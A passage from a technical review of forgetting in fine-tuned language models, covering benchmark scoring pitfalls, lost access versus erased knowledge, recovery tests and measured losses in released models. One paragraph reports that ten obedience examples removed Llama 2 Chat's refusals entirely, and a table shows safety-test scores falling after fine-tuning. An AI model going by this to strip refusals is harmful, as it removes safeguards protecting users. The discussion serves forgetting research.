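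That conclusion is premature, because the readable replies may be to easier questions. A model may state its choice clearly when it knows the answer and ramble when it doesn't. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the share of readable replies falls on harder tests. Olmo 3 32B had no unreadable replies on a set of easy school science questions, but 1.6% were unreadable on MMLU, 17.4% on MMLU-Pro and 51.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so some replies to hard questions were probably cut off before the final answer.

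The program could not read 15% of the adapted model's replies, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if all of those replies were wrong, to 75%, if all were right. The results for Llama 3 3B suggest a value in between. That model lost 11.7 points on the 21.8% of its replies that the program could not read, so about 54% of those replies contained the right answer. At the same rate, the adapted model would score about 68% and the starting model about 70.5%, a drop of two to three points instead of ten.

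A better check compares the two models on the same questions. Suppose the starting model correctly answered half of the 15% of questions that the adapted model answered unreadably. To average 70% overall, it must have got 73.5% right on the other 85%, where the adapted model got 70.6%. Accuracy therefore fell by about three points even on the questions the adapted model answered readably. Comparing 70.7% with 70.6% missed this loss of knowledge because the two figures covered different sets of questions.

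Researchers disagree about how to count unread replies. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. The study of basic mathematics excludes them from accuracy because they reflect problems with the model and not the program. That reason seems to support counting them as wrong, since a model that repeats one character forever has failed the question. Either rule can be defensible, depending on the purpose. A company whose software needs a letter should count a missing letter as a failure, but a researcher asking whether fine-tuning erased facts should exclude unread replies, since they may state the fact correctly. In the example, accuracy drops by 10 points if unread replies count as wrong and by 0.1 points if they are excluded, so a study should report both models' parse rates alongside its chosen figure.

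Evaluators can also rescore the replies by hand or with a second model. Rescoring only the replies in which the program found no answer isn't enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to judge answers. On multiple-choice tests, regular expressions alone gave the right mark 88.8% of the time. Using the small model only when they found no answer raised this to 90.5%, and using it on every reply raised it to 97.7%. Most of the errors were therefore in replies where the regular expressions found an answer but gave the wrong mark. The evaluator should also rescore both models' replies, because correcting only the adapted model's marks would hide part of a real loss. If the second model only has to identify which option the reply chose, the evaluator can withhold the correct answer, so that model has less opportunity to credit an answer the reply doesn't contain.

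Constraining the output avoids the problem of reading the answer from the model's text. The model can reason freely, after which the program adds "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of the four letters. This would test the code models' knowledge fairly. It would also give credit to a model that had stopped producing usable text, since the program would pick a letter even after a page of repeated words. A constrained score should therefore appear beside the score from free writing.

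### Free-form and fixed-option tests

Even when extraction works perfectly, tests that require a model to write out its reply usually show larger losses than tests that offer fixed options. Joshi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the US bar exam and measured nine other abilities. The table shows their results for the training settings that best balanced new learning against retention.

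| Test | How it scores a reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | fixed options | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | fixed options | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | fixed options | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | fixed options | 47.9% | 39.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | final answer must match exactly | 72.3% | 52.9% |
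| Code | runs the program | 60.1% | 45.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | rules check the text | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| WildJailbreak (resisting manipulation) | second model judges | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | second model judges | 77.2% | 65.2% |

Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points on the four fixed-option tests and 16 points on the five free-form tests. At the highest learning rate, across three training tasks and two training methods, scores dropped 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests and 20 to 49 points on the free-form tests.

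Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar gap after training four models to call software tools. MMLU, which they scored by comparing probabilities, fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, while IFEval, which they scored from written replies, fell by 7.7 to 13.1. Shi and colleagues' models, trained on short factual answers, fit the same pattern.

Extraction errors can explain only part of this gap. A correct MATH solution counts as wrong if the final answer isn't in the required box, so some of that 19-point drop may come from formatting. But the code test runs the model's program, and Joshi and colleagues replaced a standard code grader because it penalised harmless formatting differences. The safety tests use a judge instead of searching for a letter. Scores on all of these tests still fell by more than ten points.

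One interpretation is that fine-tuning leaves most knowledge in place but damages the ability to express it. A long reply gives a small weakness many chances to cause an error. If a model completes each step of a 20-step solution correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole solution right about 82% of the time. At 97% per step, it succeeds only about 54% of the time. Choosing an option takes a single comparison, so the same weakening would barely affect it. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of completed statements with numbered options also supports this interpretation.

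The other interpretation is that fixed-option scoring is too lenient to detect a loss. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of the closest wrong letter from 0.10 to 0.35. The correct letter still has the highest probability, so the score doesn't change, though the model is far less certain. The options also include the right answer, so the model may select a fact that it could no longer produce unprompted.

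But fixed-option tests can reveal large losses. When Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 400 questions and answers about recent news, TruthfulQA scores fell by 16 to 22 points while MMLU fell by 0.6 to 4.1. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of Google's one-billion-weight Gemma 3, each on a different selection of questions about compass directions. They then tested each version on school science questions by comparing probabilities. Accuracy on the easier set fell from 68.9% to between 50.1% and 61.2%. They describe the general losses as minor, but if each question has four options, correcting for guessing gives a fall in the share of answers known from 58.5% to between 33.5% and 48.3%. They trained each version only once, so some of the variation between versions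 may be due to chance.

The steady MMLU scores are therefore reasonable evidence against a large loss of the facts MMLU tests. They are much weaker evidence that the model can still produce those facts in free-form answers, or that its confidence in them hasn't dropped. The free-form tests whose scores fell most provide little evidence on either point, because they measure coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety, and few of their questions depend on general knowledge.

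The evaluator can test the same abilities with both multiple-choice and free-form questions. Joshi and colleagues suggest multiple-choice versions of the free-form tests, to help distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty eliciting it. For general knowledge, the evaluator could ask MMLU questions without the options, leaving out those that make no sense without them. If the adapted model ranks the right option first but can't give the answer without seeing the options, and the starting model could do both, fine-tuning has weakened recall without erasing the fact entirely. The evaluator can also record the average log-probability of the correct option relative to the others, which would show the fall from 0.80 to 0.40 that accuracy misses.

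## Lost access and erased knowledge

A fact is erased when the weights no longer hold the information needed to state it. If the weights still hold that information but the model doesn't produce it when tested, the model has lost access to the fact. Either one lowers a benchmark score, and researchers can't yet read facts directly from the weights, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour which has happened.

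*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives working definitions for this distinction. A model encodes a fact if it passes tasks designed to detect the fact, and knows it if it can answer questions about it. A fact that the model encodes but can't use to answer questions, even after reasoning, counts as a recall failure. A fact that it neither encodes nor knows counts as an encoding failure. A model can also seem not to encode a fact but answer correctly after reasoning, perhaps by combining other facts or by guessing well. So a correct answer doesn't quite prove that the model stored the fact, and the detection tasks can miss a fact that it did store.

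To distinguish lost access from erasure, a researcher can change the model or the prompt without adding information about the fact, then check whether the correct answer returns. Suppose a model correctly answered that an invented person, Curtis Emley, was born in Elk Grove, but answers Fresno after fine-tuning. The researcher trains it briefly on other people's birthplaces. If it now answers Elk Grove, and also recovers the correct answers to hundreds of similar questions, the facts must still have been in the weights, because the new training didn't mention them. If it still answers Fresno, the fact may be gone, or the brief training may not have restored access to it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private details that resurface after fine-tuning, likewise uses "hidden" only for behaviour, because a low rate of direct recovery doesn't show that the information has been deleted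 or that it is still stored intact.

A model can also store a fact partially. It may retain that Emley was born in a Californian city but not which one, or rank Elk Grove second out of 200 cities, so the two categories are the ends of a scale.

### A collapse within 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, which introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for lost access. They generated 200,000 fictitious people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a model from random weights on short biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about half of these people, such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?" Finally, they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the earlier questions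 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

To test recovery, Zheng and colleagues trained the damaged model for one pass through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% if they did this at any point in the first 150 steps, and 96% if they did it at the end. The retraining can't have taught the model the tested answers, because the researchers drew every attribute except the employer's city independently, from pools of 100 majors, 200 cities, 263 employers, 300 universities and 67,200 dates. A model that had learned only how to answer would average about 0.4% on these five attributes.

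They also ran the test on copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. A recovery test needs a control model that never knew the facts, and the earliest copies serve as one because they had learned few of the biographies.

The published comparison mixes two measures. The curve that collapses shows the average probability of the first token of the right answer, while the recovery curve shows the share of answers that match exactly. A model that gives the right first token a probability of 0.3 and every other token less would score 30% on the first measure and could score 100% on the second. The mismatch can't explain much of the gap, though, because a separate table gives 11% for the old questions at the end of training, and the paper's default measure is exact match. If the table uses that measure, the model lost 89 points and the recovery test brought back 85 of them.

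Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. Format specialisation, which made mT5 answer "True" to trivia, doesn't explain it, because both rounds of questions had the same wording. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, as if undoing it. Later steps moved the layers nearest the input in quite different directions. These findings show where the damage occurs, but they don't explain how a model can keep a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it.

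### Old facts that return without retraining

Palit and colleagues found a case in which a model recovered old facts without training on them again, and they worked out why. They also used fictitious people, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves. Group A's answers, such as hometowns and employers, all came from one half, and group B's came from the other. After a small transformer had learned both groups perfectly, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

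Recall of group A collapsed to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned the rest, and then declined slowly and permanently. In a version with feed-forward layers, which ordinary language models have, recall fell to 53% at step 30, returned to 93% and then gradually fell to 75%. Recall of group B barely fell during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly but did not collapse.

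To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues stripped the model down to a memory that maps keys to answers. The key for a fact combines a part that all facts share and a part of its own,

key = √α × (shared part) + √(1 − α) × (own part),

where α sets how alike the keys are. The hometown questions for two people, for example, differ only in the name. The first layer turns a key into a hidden state, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes a score for every possible answer. When training corrects one new fact, it also moves the hidden state of every other fact, by an amount proportional to the overlap of their keys, which is about α. Most of these movements cancel, because each new fact needs a different correction. But all the new answers lie in the same half, so every correction includes a push toward that half, and the pushes add up. All the old hidden states move together.

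Suppose the model gives Boston, the right answer for someone in group A, a score of 9. The best wrong city in Boston's half scores 4, and the best city in the other half scores 5. If the common shift adds 6 points to every city in the other half, the best city there reaches 11 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still beats every other city in its own half, and subtracting the 6 points would restore the right answer. The trained transformer behaved this way. When its accuracy on group A's questions was lowest, at 12%, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of those questions.

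This shared push is also fast. In the simulations, with 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, a fact's own correction enters its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the push common to all the facts enters with a weight of 1/2, or 64 times as much. The model therefore learns which half contains the new answers long before it learns where each person lives.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If the common shift has length s and a fact's own part has length σ, the own part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the state after rescaling. With σ = 1, a shift of 3 shrinks the own part to about 32%. At first this helps with the new facts, whose own parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them individually, their own parts point to the right answers, and shrinking those parts hurts. Training then reduces the shift.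 In the derivation, s grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ × m_shared − s × m_own,

where m_shared measures how much the common shift favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions, and m_own does the same for the facts' own parts. The second quantity starts negative and turns positive as the model learns, and the shift peaks when it crosses zero. Without normalisation the second term vanishes, nothing pulls the shift back, and the collapse is permanent.

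Several results support this account. The collapse disappeared when Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the transformer's answer scores, and keeping only the common part produced a shallower collapse and a recovery. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but by then the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts, as expected if the recovery depends on learning them.

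The slow erosion comes from the parts of the hidden states that are specific to each fact. These parts overlap by chance, so training on a new fact slightly shifts the hidden state of each old one. The shifts differ from fact to fact and no term in the equations reverses them, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. Each old fact drifts toward the answers of the new facts it happens to resemble. In the stripped-down model, removing the shared direction at every training step prevented the collapse entirely, yet after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45% of the old facts, no better than the 51% it recalled without the intervention. Including 16 of the 128 old facts in training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Training on some old facts counteracts the shared shift, which is why recovery tests work,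 but does little for the damage to individual facts.

The mechanism doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw. They drew the new people's attributes from the same pools as the old people's, and under that condition Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment, so other forms are possible.

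### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then moved to OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights that learned its facts from ordinary text. They used 422 old facts that the model could state, or nearly state, before fine-tuning, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters. The model initially recalled 87% of them. They then trained it on either invented people or real but obscure products and their manufacturers, and chose new answers that began with different tokens from the old ones.

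When the model learned facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded, as in the small models. When it learned facts about real products, recall fell and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues explain the difference by how much a name suggests the answer, since a car's name hints at its maker but an invented person's name gives no hint of an employer. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model with real products, and training never reverses the shift.

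To test whether the facts were still in the model, they edited its weights. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled according to the input. They removed the largest piece of the change in each of 112 matrices. This piece typically made up about 15% of the change by squared size. As a control, they removed a random piece of equal size. The table gives recall before and after these edits.

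| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, largest piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, largest piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

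At step 400, the edit recovered 24 of the 32 points lost to the real products and 32 of the 49 lost to the invented people. The remaining 8 and 17 points may be erosion.

One objection is that the edit partly restores the starting model. Removing the whole change would bring back every old fact, but it wouldn't show what the adapted weights contain. The random control doesn't answer this objection, because removing a random piece undoes almost none of the training. Palit and colleagues answer it by comparing models that know equally many new facts. With real products, when both models knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones, while the unedited model, measured at that point in its training, recalled 73%. At 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than undo part of the training. A useful further control would shrink the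 whole change to 92% of its length, which removes 15% of its squared size, as the edit does, but evenly. It also seems unlikely that the removed pieces contained the facts, since a piece that adds one fixed vector has little room for several hundred separate answers.

A smaller example of hidden knowledge appeared in the first 30 steps of training, when recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% although the model wasn't practising them. The starting model got 54 facts wrong, but for 47 of them it already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers. It missed these because it gave a higher probability to continuing the sentence with something that wasn't an answer, so its score understated what it knew. Training on documents that state facts corrected some of these errors.

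These results come from one small model, with new facts chosen to produce the shift. Palit and colleagues expect the recovery driven by normalisation to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general.

### Evidence of overwriting

A model without spare capacity can't learn new material and keep everything it already knew. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store two to four bits of information per weight. By those estimates, their 6-million-weight model, which could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, could store at most about 3 megabytes. With a strong penalty on changes to their English predictions, the models that were small or had trained longest never reached the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty they reached it, but their English got much worse.

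Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on old data, and they ran no recovery test, so most of their results can't distinguish erased knowledge from lost access. The penalised runs come closest to doing so. The penalty directly trains the model to reproduce its old predictions, so if the model had room for both languages, training would have tended to bring the English back. The failure to fit both suggests that new information displaced old. This result concerns general skill at predicting English text, and the study didn't test individual facts.

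Many real adaptations may not reach this limit. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning sets, described earlier, contained 9,600 answers of about 30 tokens each. Even if every token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 131,072, which takes 17 bits per token, a set would hold about 5 million bits. A model with three billion weights can store at least 6 billion bits, so the new answers would displace less than 0.1% of its capacity. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens could reach the limit, as could fine-tuning a small model that developers have trained for very long to avoid the cost of running a larger one. Marek and colleagues mention up to 60,000 training tokens per weight for such small models, while the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 had about 180.

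Training can overwrite facts long before a model is full, because the updates aren't confined to unused weights. Marek and colleagues found that a higher learning rate during fine-tuning caused more forgetting, even when the final loss on the new text was the same. Lowering the rate required proportionally more steps and brought diminishing returns. Some of this forgetting may be lost access rather than erased knowledge, since the collapse in Palit and colleagues' models was also deeper at higher learning rates and partly reversed itself.

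Experiments that add new facts to a model have long seemed the clearest case of overwriting. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted real facts by how reliably a Google model could already state them, then fine-tuned it on facts it didn't know. The model learned these slowly. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best was 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% once it had fitted the unknown ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found, using synthetic biographies, that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly corrupted the memories in a model's feed-forward layers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, likewise treat the new errors as a by-product of degraded knowledge.

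Palit and colleagues' results make these experiments less conclusive. Their run with real products resembles that of Gekhman and colleagues, with a similar drop in known facts by the time the model had learned the new ones. Removing one direction reversed three quarters of the drop. A drop of this kind can evidently consist mostly of lost access, though a different model with different facts might not respond in the same way. The Palit paper, which Zucchet co-wrote, also reinterprets the earlier result as a sharp drop that some practice on old data reverses. In a 2026 paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues still describe the mechanism behind such errors as insufficiently understood.

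*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained twenty batches of facts into a model, one after another. When facts had been taught by repeating a single statement and the model could no longer answer any question about them, 225 of its 327 wrong answers (68.8%) contained material from a fact taught later. The model could still use a fact supplied in the prompt, so the training hadn't simply broken its ability to answer. The paper suggests that the model selectively lost access to the earlier facts. The later facts clearly interfere with the earlier ones, but these wrong answers would appear whether the earlier facts were still stored and outcompeted or had been erased.

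### Does recovery show that nothing was lost?

Real facts are related, so retraining a model on some of them can help it work out others. A model that relearns the capitals of ten countries may guess the eleventh from what it knows about large cities. A real fact that the model recovers may therefore still have been lost. For the synthetic biographies, it is nearly right to conclude that a recovered fact was never lost, because retraining on one person's hometown reveals nothing about another's.

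The remedy is to give the same retraining to a control model that never knew the tested facts. Suppose a starting model scores 90% on a set of facts, the adapted model scores 40%, and brief retraining on related facts raises this to 80%. If a control model scores 30% after the same retraining, counting all 40 recovered points as restored access would overstate how much the adapted model still knows. If the adapted model answers 90% of the questions correctly on facts it still holds, and 30% on facts it has lost, then a score of 80% means that it holds 83% of the facts, since 0.83 × 90 + 0.17 × 30 ≈ 80. A score of 50% would mean that it holds a third, although the raw score might suggest more than half.

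A control is most needed when the repair itself can store knowledge. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network to a fine-tuned model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. On six models, fine-tuned in three fields that the method hadn't trained on, it brought the average score on 15 general benchmarks back to 93.4% of the base models' average. The paper describes this as recovering forgotten capabilities, which is fair from a user's point of view. But the method learned what corrections to make from labelled examples of general tasks, and the added network has about 10 million weights, which could hold some 20 million bits at two bits per weight. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the recovered performance came from the fine-tuned model and how much from the repair. Attaching the same kind of network to a model that had never had the capabilities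 would help to separate the two.

A similar doubt applies to one of Zheng and colleagues' examples. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in a test, but after training on ten examples meant to make it obedient, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then restored the refusal rate to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as recovery, because ten refusals can't contain all the original safety training. But refusal is one simple behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never had any safety training. Running the procedure on such a model would show whether they can.

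Researchers can also measure how quickly a model relearns the forgotten facts themselves. Psychologists have used this idea since Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s, and Palit and colleagues note that early neural networks also relearned forgotten material faster than they learned new material. If a model needs 20 steps to relearn a fact it used to know and 100 to learn a new one, some trace must have remained, provided the two facts are equally difficult. Facts that the starting model knew tend to be famous ones with more related material in its training data, so a model might learn them faster even if fine-tuning had erased them completely.

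A failed recovery doesn't prove erasure either. The researcher may have used too few examples, the wrong prompt or too little training. When OLMo was trained further on the real products, recall of the old facts fell to 55% and kept falling. A researcher who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that the missing facts were erased, but the weight edit brought most of them back. Erasure is more credible when several unrelated methods all stop at about the same level, and when the model relearns the missing facts no faster than new ones. The rank of the right answer among all plausible answers is also useful evidence. If the correct city is on average in the middle of a list of 200, little is left of the fact. In the collapse Palit and colleagues studied, the right answer ranked first within its half of the candidates 86% of the time, which leaves little doubt that the knowledge was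 still there.

### From invented people to world knowledge

Researchers use invented people so that they know exactly which facts a model has seen, and so that no fact can be inferred from another. Zucchet and colleagues also use a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the performance of a model that knows the possible answers but not which person each belongs to. If there are 200 equally likely cities, that model's loss on the city is log 200, or about 5.3 nats. Researchers can't calculate this baseline for questions about real events, such as the French Revolution.

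The same features limit what the experiments can show about ordinary knowledge. World knowledge is redundant. The lives of a war's generals and the treaties that followed help establish its date, so a model that loses the date may be able to rebuild it from those other facts. This could make real knowledge harder to lose than a list of birthplaces, but it also makes a successful recovery harder to interpret. Real facts also vary widely in how often they occur in training data, whereas each of Zheng and colleagues' people had five short biographies.

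*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proposes that a model trained on obscure facts learns to guess plausible answers from the type of question, and that these guesses then override other, less popular knowledge. Training on well-known facts discourages this habit. The habit resembles the shared shift that persisted when OLMo learned about real products. Gekhman and colleagues had warned that invented facts might behave differently from real ones, and the OLMo runs support this. Learning either kind of fact hid old knowledge, but the knowledge returned by itself only when the new facts were about invented people. A study that used only invented people would therefore have overestimated recovery.

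The size and content of the new training also differ from most practical adaptation. Zheng and colleagues saw little forgetting after training on 20 or 200 new people, but pronounced forgetting with 2,000 or more. Their main experiment added 20,000 people to the 100,000 the model had already been trained on. Adapting a model to write headlines or call software tools involves far fewer arbitrary facts, and the resulting shift may favour a style or length of reply instead of a set of cities. It is not known whether that shift could be reversed in the same way.

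Researchers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by teaching a real model a few thousand invented facts, adapting it to a domain as usual, and then running a recovery test on those facts. An identical model that was never taught them would be the control. The test would likely overstate the loss of pretraining knowledge, because newly taught facts are probably easier to lose than facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

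## Measured costs of adaptation in practice

Many experiments on forgetting use unrealistic training, such as five narrow writing tasks in a row. Harmon and colleagues instead studied models that developers had already adapted and released, comparing each with the model it came from. They tested almost 30 such pairs on 12 public benchmarks, sorted the questions into nine categories, and counted forgotten and gained answers using their correction for guessing.

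The table below gives some of the results, with model sizes in billions of weights. The liberal arts category comes closest to a test of general knowledge because it covers 19 MMLU subjects such as law, history, psychology and geography. The two liberal arts columns give the share of questions that the starting model and the adapted model answered correctly.

| Adapted model | Training | Forgotten, all categories | Gained, all categories | Liberal arts before | Liberal arts after |
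|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | continued pretraining on code | 6.4% | 5.1% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | continued pretraining on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% | 74.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% | 64.6% | 67.5% |
| QwQ 32B | reasoning, from a base model | 5.4% | 10.3% | 81.9% | 86.1% |
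| LIMO 32B | reasoning, small dataset | 2.6% | 6.2% | 80.9% | 83.7% |
| s1.1 7B | reasoning, small dataset | 7.7% | 9.1% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| OpenThinker2 32B | reasoning, large dataset | 2.9% | 5.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| OpenThinker 7B | reasoning, large dataset | 12.6% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 59.2% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | reasoning about code, large dataset | 17.7% | 6.7% | 73.0% | 52.8% |
| OpenMath2 8B | mathematics, large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% | 64.6% | 25.5% |

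Measured changes in liberal arts scores ranged from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 39 points, and reasoning training on large datasets produced both extremes.

### Continued pretraining

The four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder lost between 6.4% and 8.0% of all answers and gained between 4.2% and 6.2%. Their share of correct answers in liberal arts fell by four to seven percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained similarly on mathematical text, did much worse, losing 20.0% of the liberal arts answers and gaining 1.6%.

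This loss is among the hardest in the study to explain away, because the starting model and the adapted one are both base models and Harmon and colleagues gave them the same kind of prompt. On MMLU, that prompt asked for an answer without written reasoning. The loss may still include more than forgotten facts, since a model that has read a great deal of mathematics might have become worse at reading a question about law. The share known fell slightly even in the mathematics category, from 47.3% to 43.1%. Most of those questions also come from MMLU, so the adapted model could not write out solutions like those in its new training text.

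Continued pretraining does not always lower general scores. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yıldız and colleagues in which most models kept improving and only Llama 2 models got worse. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting, and small net gains in several cases, in models that its researchers adapted to clinical text and then tested on German versions of general benchmarks, including a professional translation of MMLU. But these are average scores, and a model that got better at German could score higher while forgetting some facts.

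### Instruction tuning

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models lost little general knowledge during instruction tuning. At every size from 3 to 32 billion parameters, they gained more correct answers than they lost, and the share of liberal arts questions they answered correctly stayed within about two percentage points of its starting value.

Instruction tuning reduced general knowledge more in models that had already specialised. All four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder lost more correct answers than they gained when Alibaba instruction-tuned them. The smallest started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which answered 65.3% of the liberal arts questions correctly. Its score fell to 59.2% after continued pretraining on code and to 48.4% after instruction tuning. When the same base model was instruction-tuned directly, it scored 63.3%. The two rounds together lowered the largest model's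 score by six points, compared with seventeen for the smallest. An evaluator who compared scores only before and after the last round would miss the loss from the code pretraining.

The averages also include two categories with much larger losses. In the category Harmon and colleagues call culture, instruction tuning made Qwen2.5 7B forget 16.5% of the answers and gain 5.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B forgot 25.3% and gained 3.9%. In the category they call knowledge, Qwen2.5 14B forgot 23.4% and gained 5.1%. The names of these categories suggest that instruction tuning especially erodes a model's knowledge of the world.

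The tests in these categories do not support that reading. Culture consists of two tests, one on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and one on recommending films. Knowledge combines two MMLU subjects, miscellaneous and global facts, with a test of counting objects and a reading test on short stories included in the prompt. Harmon and colleagues also formed the nine categories by grouping tests with similar patterns of forgetting and improvement, so a few tests with unusually large losses would end up in a category of their own. The spike is therefore partly a result of the grouping.

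Guessing and differences in prompts may also enlarge the spikes. The sport test has only two possible answers, and on such questions the corrected forgetting rate can reach 6.3% for an unchanged model that guesses afresh each time. The base models' prompts included solved examples showing what counts as a plausible sentence or a good recommendation, while the instruction-tuned models had to infer this from the question. The liberal arts figures are a better guide to general knowledge.

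### Reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers use either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning, and Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting with both. Models trained from a base model improved greatly in mathematics and logic. QwQ 32B, for example, went from answering 64.4% of the mathematics questions correctly to 92.2%. Part of this gain comes from how the models were tested, because the base model had to answer most of those questions without writing out its reasoning.

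Two 7-billion-weight models allow a more controlled comparison, since both started from Qwen2.5-Math. DeepSeek trained one to imitate the solutions of its larger reasoning model, R1. That model answered 57.4% of all questions correctly, up from 50.1%, and 56.2% of liberal arts questions, up from 49.5%. The other is Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, whose training included reinforcement learning. It answered only 30.1% of all questions and 24.5% of liberal arts questions correctly, and it was the model that sometimes replied with random text in several languages. Because both models started with the same weights, the poor result reflects Alibaba's training recipe, and how the model answers test questions, more than the effects of reasoning training in general.

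Small reasoning datasets did little harm to models that already followed instructions. The s1.1 and LIMO models were trained on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer. The 32-billion-parameter versions forgot 2.6% to 3.9% of answers and gained about 6%. Those losses are no larger than the measurement error. A model that reliably answers 74.3% of four-option questions correctly, as their starting model did, and guesses afresh on the rest would show about 3.6% forgetting even without fine-tuning.

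Results from large datasets varied much more, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences. OpenThinker2 32B, which trained on a broad mixture of problems, forgot 2.9%. The two Nemotron models, which trained on reasoning about code, forgot 17.7% and 14.9%, but formatting errors may account for some of this, since these are the models that put answers inside Python code or wrote a number where the scoring program required a letter.

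OpenMath2 has the worst result in the study, and its figures are probably the least informative about knowledge. Harmon and colleagues list it among the models that started from an instruction-tuned version. But its shares known before training match those they report for the Llama 3.1 base model in every category, so the two sides of the comparison probably had different prompts. The share it knew in mathematics, the subject of its training, also fell by half, from 30.5% to 15.0%. That training should not have halved its mathematical ability, so the model more likely had trouble with the form of the test.

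### A small mathematics dataset and a large engineering loss

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, but to fine-tune three smaller instruction-tuned models. They compared each model's scores on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro before and after fine-tuning. The table shows eight of the subjects.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
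|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| Psychology | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |

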